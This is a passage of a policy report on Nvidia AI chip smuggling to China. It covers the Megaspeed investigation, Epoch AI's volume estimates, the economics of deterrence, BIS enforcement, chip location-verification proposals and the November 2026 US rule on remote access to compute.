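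Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, could be a far larger smuggling case or not one. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings that Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) summarises. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on the difference of about 50,000 GPUs, some of which might be in storage, in transit, or with a lawful buyer elsewhere in the region.

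Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to run an internal inquiry, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* noted in early November 2026 that the allegations were unproven and no charges were public. Later that month the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist, which requires no conviction. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke its laws.

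Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, re-exported chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move advanced American AI chips out of the country, and the ministry never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

### Prices and what the buyer gives up

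Court cases and press investigations provide enough prices to estimate the premium for a smuggled chip. The first two rows below show what smugglers paid in the United States, and the others show what buyers paid in China. The calculation assumes eight chips per board or server.

| Transaction | Chips | Total price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's first order, boards only | 480 | $10.8 million | $22,500 |
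| Lui's alleged order, complete servers | 216 | $7.6 million | $35,000 |
| Resale in China, first dealer | about 2,000 | $103 million | $51,500 |
| Resale in China, second dealer | 2,400 | $120 million | $50,000 |
| Resale in China, third dealer | 4,800 | $230 million | $48,000 |

The resale prices in the reports that Epoch AI compiled are surprisingly close together. They imply a premium of about 40 per cent over the price of complete servers. Epoch AI also has the original cost for two of the three resales, which had mark-ups of about 28 and 106 per cent. It gives a general range of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

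A premium of that size means a smuggler can lose some chips and still profit. Ignoring freight, bribes and the risk of prison, a smuggler who buys at $35,000 and sells at $50,000 breaks even if agents seize 30 per cent of the goods. If the selling price is double the purchase price, the break-even rate is 50 per cent. Prison sentences can be short. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

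A higher price acts as a tax on compute for the buyer. In the earlier short-run example of chip demand, buyers cut purchases by 0.5 per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent. If that elasticity stayed constant, a 50 per cent premium would cut purchases by about 18 per cent. Chinese developers have good reasons to pay the premium. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Washington research institute CNAS counted 22 notable models that had been built entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, and only two of them had used Chinese chips.

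Nvidia argues that smuggled systems are a bad purchase. In WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the company called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it provides no service or support for diverted systems. It told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter", both technically and economically.

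A chip is worth less without the maker's support. If, for example, 10 per cent of chips fail permanently each year with the maker's repairs and 20 per cent without them, a buyer with support still has 73 per cent of its chips after three years, and a buyer without it has 51 per cent. But dealers in China keep finding customers at $50,000, and those customers presumably know that Nvidia won't repair the chips.

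Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smuggling schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or even a million GPUs that frontier development needs. He thought they could still serve research institutions or military users running simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the claim about military use, saying China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces.

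### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. On Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total at the median, a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

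Epoch AI built two models to estimate the volume of smuggled chips. The diversion model counts chips leaving lawful supply chains, starting with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 totaling about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so about nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases that no court has fully tested. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China and that Megaspeed's contribution could be as low as zero. It then subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reporting and scales the result up for undetected smuggling.

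The scaling matters more than anything else in the model. Epoch AI's main text gives a median detection rate of 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives a median of 24.5 per cent and an interval of 10 to 60 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects more detection than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

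A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Adding three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others, then subtracting a fifth of the total for bad reporting, gives about 150,000 H100e.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

The mismatch between text and footnote changes only the bottom of the range, by about 60,000 H100e. Assuming a detection rate of 10 per cent rather than 20 per cent changes the estimate by 750,000. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is meant to cover cases like Lui's. His alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, but prosecutors announced the case only in October 2026, after Epoch AI had published. At the price of his 27 servers, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

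With its full set of uncertainties, the diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale model estimates the number of smuggled chips from dealers' sales in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, and for most of the period 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade.

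If 75 dealers each sold 1,500 chips a year, the annual total would be 112,500, or about 137,000 after the allowance. But 38 dealers at the lowest volume would sell fewer than 8,000, and 150 at the highest would sell 1.8 million. The full model gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The model could also count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another.

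Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. Both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging raises the combined median and narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are independent. Both models rely partly on the same news reports, and five cases appear in both lists, so the interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

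### Earlier estimates and what they share

In a CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They modelled two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries. In the second, a real cloud company acts as a front, buying chips in bulk directly from server builders and re-exporting some of them.

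A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls this evidence patchy and likely unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025. Epoch AI compares the results as follows, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk after | Epoch AI |
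|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates broadly agree, but they are closely related. ChinaTalk's starts from the CNAS number. Epoch AI took its 2024 dealer count and its usual range of sales per dealer from CNAS, and Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria all commented on Epoch AI's work. The most independent evidence is Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, especially the Supermicro indictment, which came after the CNAS report. Most of the remaining gap between the estimates arises because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were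 recent, powerful models.

### Why volume rose in 2025, and the evidence from 2026

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. The average smuggled chip was about 1.8 times as powerful as in 2024, because by 2025 roughly half were Nvidia's new Blackwell models.

American policy also gave buyers and smugglers reasons to hurry. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, before BIS began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025. After the requirement cut off that supply, more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China between April and July, according to the Financial Times.

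The AI Diffusion Rule set a second deadline, as it would have required licences for shipments to Southeast Asia from 13 May 2025. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that in January 2025 Liaw allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to hurry to beat that date. About a fifth of the alleged Supermicro shipments by value went out in the few weeks before it.

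The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates stop at the end of 2025. Later evidence is mixed. The US government now licenses some H200 sales to China, which leaves less reason to smuggle that chip, and prosecutors have broken up several large networks. But Blackwell chips are still under export controls, and The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed US official said DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on them.

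In newer cases, buyers have also tried other suppliers and countries. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), a CBS News investigation published in November found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia.

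## Enforcing chip controls: what it costs and what it stops

A smuggler who buys a chip for $35,000 and sells it in China for $50,000 has $15,000 to cover his costs and his risks. Enforcement works by making those risks outweigh the $15,000.

### When smuggling pays

Let *C* be the price the smuggler pays for a chip, *R* the price he gets in China, *h* his handling costs, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *F* the fine. If he is caught, he loses the sale and pays the fine, so the trade pays when

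*R* − *C* > *h* + *p*(*R* + *F*)

The table gives the highest chance of capture at which smuggling a chip bought for $35,000 still breaks even. It uses the prices from the earlier break-even example and adds handling costs and fines, which that example left out. The handling cost of $2,000 is a guess. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum fine as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. For an eight-chip server that sells for $400,000, twice the value is the larger amount, at $800,000, or $100,000 per chip.

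| What the smuggler loses if caught | Resale at $50,000 | Resale at $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The goods only | 26% | 47% |
| The goods and a tenth of the maximum fine | 22% | 39% |
| The goods and the maximum fine | 9% | 16% |

Suppose smugglers now lose one shipment in ten. If they lose only the goods when caught, the trade becomes unprofitable at the lower price once they lose more than one shipment in four, and at the higher price once they lose nearly one in two. If they also expect to pay the maximum fine, losing one in ten already makes the trade unprofitable at the lower price.

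Nobody knows how much chip smuggling is detected, but Epoch AI's median guess is a quarter. Some of that is discovered only after the chips have reached China, where American agents can't seize them. Fines are also hard to collect from shell companies and fugitives. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, called the current penalties "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to Free Press Journal. Higher maximum fines would worry companies with assets in the United States, but would have little effect on shell companies that can't pay the existing ones.

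Prison is harder to avoid than a fine. The Supermicro defendants faced up to 20 years each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of prison in fiscal 2025, or about 41 months per conviction. That average is a poor guide to chip smugglers' sentences, because it also covers gun traffickers and a man convicted of conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl. At least one chip smuggler got a year and a day. In the example above, selling 2,400 chips at $50,000 each yields a profit of about $31 million. For the risk of prison alone to deter a smuggler with a one-in-four chance of serving a year, avoiding that year would have to be worth about $125 million to him. Helpers who repack boxes for wages should be much easier to deter.

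The thresholds in the table assume a fixed resale price, but seizures push the price up. If smugglers compete with one another and risk only their goods, the price should settle near (*C* + *h*)/(1 − *p*). At a seizure rate of 25 per cent this is about $49,000, close to what dealers in China charge, although other combinations of cost and risk would fit equally well. At 50 per cent it is $74,000. Chinese buyers would then buy 31 per cent fewer chips than at $35,000 with the short-run demand elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier example, and 67 per cent fewer with the long-run figure of 1.5. Better enforcement shrinks the trade gradually, and some smuggling continues as long as a few buyers are willing to pay very high prices.

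### Money, staff and checks

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, according to the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. He told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027, which would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets aside $414.2 million for the whole bureau, including licensing, which is less than the $450 million requested.

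Purchases by two customers give a sense of how much trade these officials have to police. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case, bought $2.5 billion of servers. The non-profit C4ADS linked another $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Together, these purchases over several years total nearly sixty times the unit's annual budget. The unit also has to cover aircraft parts, firearms, toxins and everything else on the control list.

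BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, which would be roughly 65 for each of 25 officers. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected only 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, or about one in 10,000, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Most of those exports were presumably harmless, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in enforcement. But checks in China would not catch a server recorded as being in Thailand.

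The auditors also found that BIS often failed to follow up. Of 642 checks selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in the bureau's system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Managers learnt of the problem from the audit.

In fiscal 2025, BIS's enforcement unit cost $87 million, and its cases brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Cadence, the design software firm, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Revenue depends heavily on a few settlements with large companies, so it is a poor measure of how much smuggling BIS stops.

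Paying informants could increase detection for less money than hiring agents. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help to collect. For a fine the size of Cadence's, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. An employee who exposed a shell company with no money might get nothing, so the scheme would work best at large manufacturers and distributors.

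### How replicas defeat an inspection

An inspector usually counts machines and compares the serial numbers on their labels with a list. A label identifies only the box it is on, so in the Supermicro case, relabelled replicas could allegedly stand in for servers already in China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

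They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica would lack. Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips a customer still has. Export records show how many it has received over time, but the general record-keeping rules don't require it to log what it still has.

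Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing, 20 requests have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If four-fifths are missing, two requests have a 96 per cent chance. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so a few extra removals should be a small burden. Embassy staff would still have to recognise a fake or a chip with another chip's number on it.

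Some warning signs can be spotted without a visit. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai company buying Supermicro's servers lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run them. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in total. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, not a "red flag". A startup may well order servers before its building is ready, but a seller can ask where the servers will be kept until then.

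### The Megaspeed investigation

The US government can take years to act on even a well-founded suspicion. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited a site with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list that month. The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026.

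Much of what the public knows about the delay comes from press reports citing officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked BIS investigators for a meeting and said Kessler had given him permission to contact them. They declined. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe*, citing the New York Times, reports that some investigators feared the contact could compromise the inquiry because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject.

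Supervisors then told BIS staff to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work and later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Other agencies had proposed putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but Commerce did not act on the proposal at the time.

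None of this shows that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision to pause. Commerce says it handled the case according to regulations, and Kessler told his staff in writing to do the same. Nvidia says it was providing information and seeking guidance. Prosecutors also often ask other agencies to hold back while they build a case. But a criminal case needs much stronger evidence than a blacklisting, and a customer under investigation can keep buying from distributors while prosecutors gather it.

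The government also relied partly on Nvidia's own inspections. Nvidia reported that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be, but according to Bloomberg's analysis, it had not counted the roughly 50,000 GPUs behind the smuggling suspicion, which hardware partners had sold. Nvidia later said it had inspected warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not disclose how many chips it found. In December 2025 it promised to revisit Megaspeed's data centres, and in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

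### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is meant to show where a chip is without an inspector having to visit. It relies on a cryptographic key inside the chip and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against its record of the chip.
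4. The server multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of the signal and divides by two, because the signal made a return journey.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, it came from at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the reply can't have come from Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds.

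The random number stops the chip from preparing its answer in advance, and the signature stops another machine from answering for it unless someone has extracted the key. A smuggler can add delay, but that makes the chip look farther away and therefore more suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast connections can also cut the delay. That could fool a server that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses the physical limit. A radio signal travels at close to the speed of light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler who gained control of the trusted server could falsify the measurement.

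The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to get a reply in under two milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Ordinary network delay could make a chip that really is in Hanoi fail that test. Using several servers in different directions would help, as would repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. At the top of that range, a worldwide network would cost about a tenth of BIS's current enforcement budget. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so the method misses diversion during shipping. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline after it arrives. BIS would then have to treat a failure to respond as grounds for an investigation, even though some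 unresponsive chips will be broken or in storage. And even if a chip responds from Malaysia, a customer in China may be using it remotely.

Harithas suggests tracking chips in transit. Certified distributors would sell them, and preapproved carriers would move them with digital waybills and tell BIS about any shipment that didn't arrive on time. This might have exposed the unmarked boxes in the Supermicro case, but it wouldn't help once a buyer had signed for the chips.

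### Meters and chips that need a licence

Two other methods measure what chips are doing but don't identify who owns them. Power meters can reveal a large computing site, but Ansari notes that they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling without other evidence. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. It does worse when users spread training across several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

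Meters inside the chip would count its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A more ambitious design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. The chip stops when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

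A chip that stopped working without American permission would be worth much less in China. The licence would therefore reduce *R* in the smuggler's calculation, which may deter smuggling more than raising *p* would. But no working prototype exists, and the licensing blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface. The millions of chips already in use would not have them.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

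Nvidia has built a milder version of location checking. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported in December 2025 that customers could choose to install software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software would be available first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger means of proving their identity than earlier models.

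By early November 2026, Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the resulting system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. Elsewhere enrolment remained voluntary, and the software did not automatically send every customer's location data to Nvidia. On 30 November the company extended the requirement to some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States and promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported a year earlier.

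The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

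The Act may not lead to any chip being timed. The March text gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman has no legal training, but sensibly objects that a company can prepare for an audit if it knows when the auditors are coming. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. Either option could allow another warehouse full of replicas.

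The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Since then, Nvidia's own requirement for overseas customers has made it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. It is still unclear whether tracking can resist a determined smuggler.

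Nvidia also says it follows the law as written and that officials are responsible for identifying suspicious buyers. Legally, this is partly right. A manufacturer isn't liable for what a reseller does later unless it knows of the planned diversion. But under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company can't escape that duty by avoiding the answers.

Tracking could also drive customers away. Calls in Washington for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, which the company strongly denies having. Software experts have said Nvidia could verify location without weakening security. Timing a chip's reply requires only a signature and a clock, and doesn't let anyone switch the chip off. Foreign customers may still doubt that the United States will stop at location checks, particularly when some researchers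 are proposing chips that need a licence to run.

### Costs for exporters

Exporters carry much of the cost of enforcement. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. The average was 38 days in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In mid-2025 officials described the backlog as the worst in more than thirty years, with billions of dollars' worth of goods waiting. The 62-day average covers only processed applications, so it can look acceptable while others sit untouched.

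Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds no plan in the proposed budget to clear the backlog or improve guidance. The licensing side would get 38 more engineers and technical experts, but they would support enforcement. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a bureau that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Careful companies are affected most, because they wait for an answer before they ship.

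Lost sales are larger but harder to attribute. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, but it has stopped selling licensed H200s there and tells investors to expect no revenue from the country. Much of that loss comes from American restrictions and Chinese policy, and would remain even if nobody smuggled chips. Slow licensing adds to the loss. The head of the U.S.-China Business Council said in 2025 that Chinese customers were already turning to other suppliers while they waited for licenses.

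### Cooperation from transit states

American agents can't search a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia on their own authority. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of news reports. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go to other countries without ever entering Singapore. Singaporean customs officers therefore can't inspect them, even if a Singaporean company handles the paperwork.

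Wong says Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls or that break its own laws. Singapore opened an investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 and helped with the American site visit in June. In November 2026, Wong offered to help with more checks, a day after Washington announced a licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

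Malaysia has more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021 and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with the American rules, and said Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it had the details. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and would need shipping manifests before it could proceed. American investigators may hold intelligence that they don't want to share with a foreign ministry. If so, each government could end up waiting for the other while the chips are moved elsewhere.

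## Legal access: rented computing power and licensed sales

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. From December 2025, it could also hope to buy some slightly older ones with the US government's permission.

### How offshore rental worked

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever in the world the chips are going. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company therefore couldn't fill its own data centre in Malaysia with H100s without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and choose its own customers.

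The Malaysian operator bought the servers, installed them and leased computing time to a Chinese developer. The chips stayed in Malaysia while the developer's engineers logged in from China, uploaded their data and code, trained a model and downloaded the weights.

BIS guidance had suggested that renting out computing capacity was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice that a company doing this does not ship "any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so export rules don't cover the service. In 2025 BIS also said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have limited the practice. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies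 would suggest.

Renting had advantages over smuggling. The customer paid no smuggler's premium, Nvidia would repair the chips, and an operator could openly build a cluster far larger than most smugglers could supply. But the customer didn't own the chips, and would lose access if the operator became unwilling or unable to provide them. A change in US policy could cause that, but it wouldn't stop a smuggled chip from working.

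Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rented are rough but fairly consistent. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. In October 2026, before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the share would be roughly one-third by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

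Aqib Zakaria's figures seem to imply a higher rented share because they leave out the foreign chips inside China. Zakaria gives almost one million H100e in Southeast Asia and perhaps one million in Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI's median estimates put all the chips in China, including smuggled ones, at about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Zakaria's figure for Southeast Asia makes the rented share about 35 per cent, or somewhat less if the stock in China has grown since.

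If Chinese developers lost 30 per cent of their compute, they would need methods about 1.4 times as efficient to get the same results from the remainder. The loss would also be sudden, because an operator can end a rental within days, while a ban on new chip sales takes years to shrink the stock a rival already owns.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale thinks the wording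 reflects a split within the government over whether to issue the rule at all, and if so, BIS may not have wanted the rule it has to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, added up across all the chips those companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. National Law Review gives equivalents for other hardware.

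| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice as much every year without a licence.

BIS also says that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia had set a similar condition in early November, telling data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 40,000 of them to Chinese companies would meet the older limit, and probably Nvidia's condition too, but would exceed the new threshold more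 than fifty times over.

Under BIS's reading, some past rentals were violations, and the agency advises the companies responsible to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and operators who relied on the earlier guidance have good reason to dispute them.

Operators can't get around the rule's threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if only a digital connection links them. Waiting until the chips have arrived to take on Chinese customers doesn't avoid the rule either. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer requiring a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

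Exporters must now obtain the data centre's records of screening its own customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The test is based on headquarters, so the rule still covers a subsidiary after its sale to another Chinese owner, as when Huawei sold Honor.

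Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble as also extending the licence requirement to non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. If BIS takes its 2025 average of 62 days to process an application, an operator would need to apply within about four weeks of 19 November to get a decision by the deadline.

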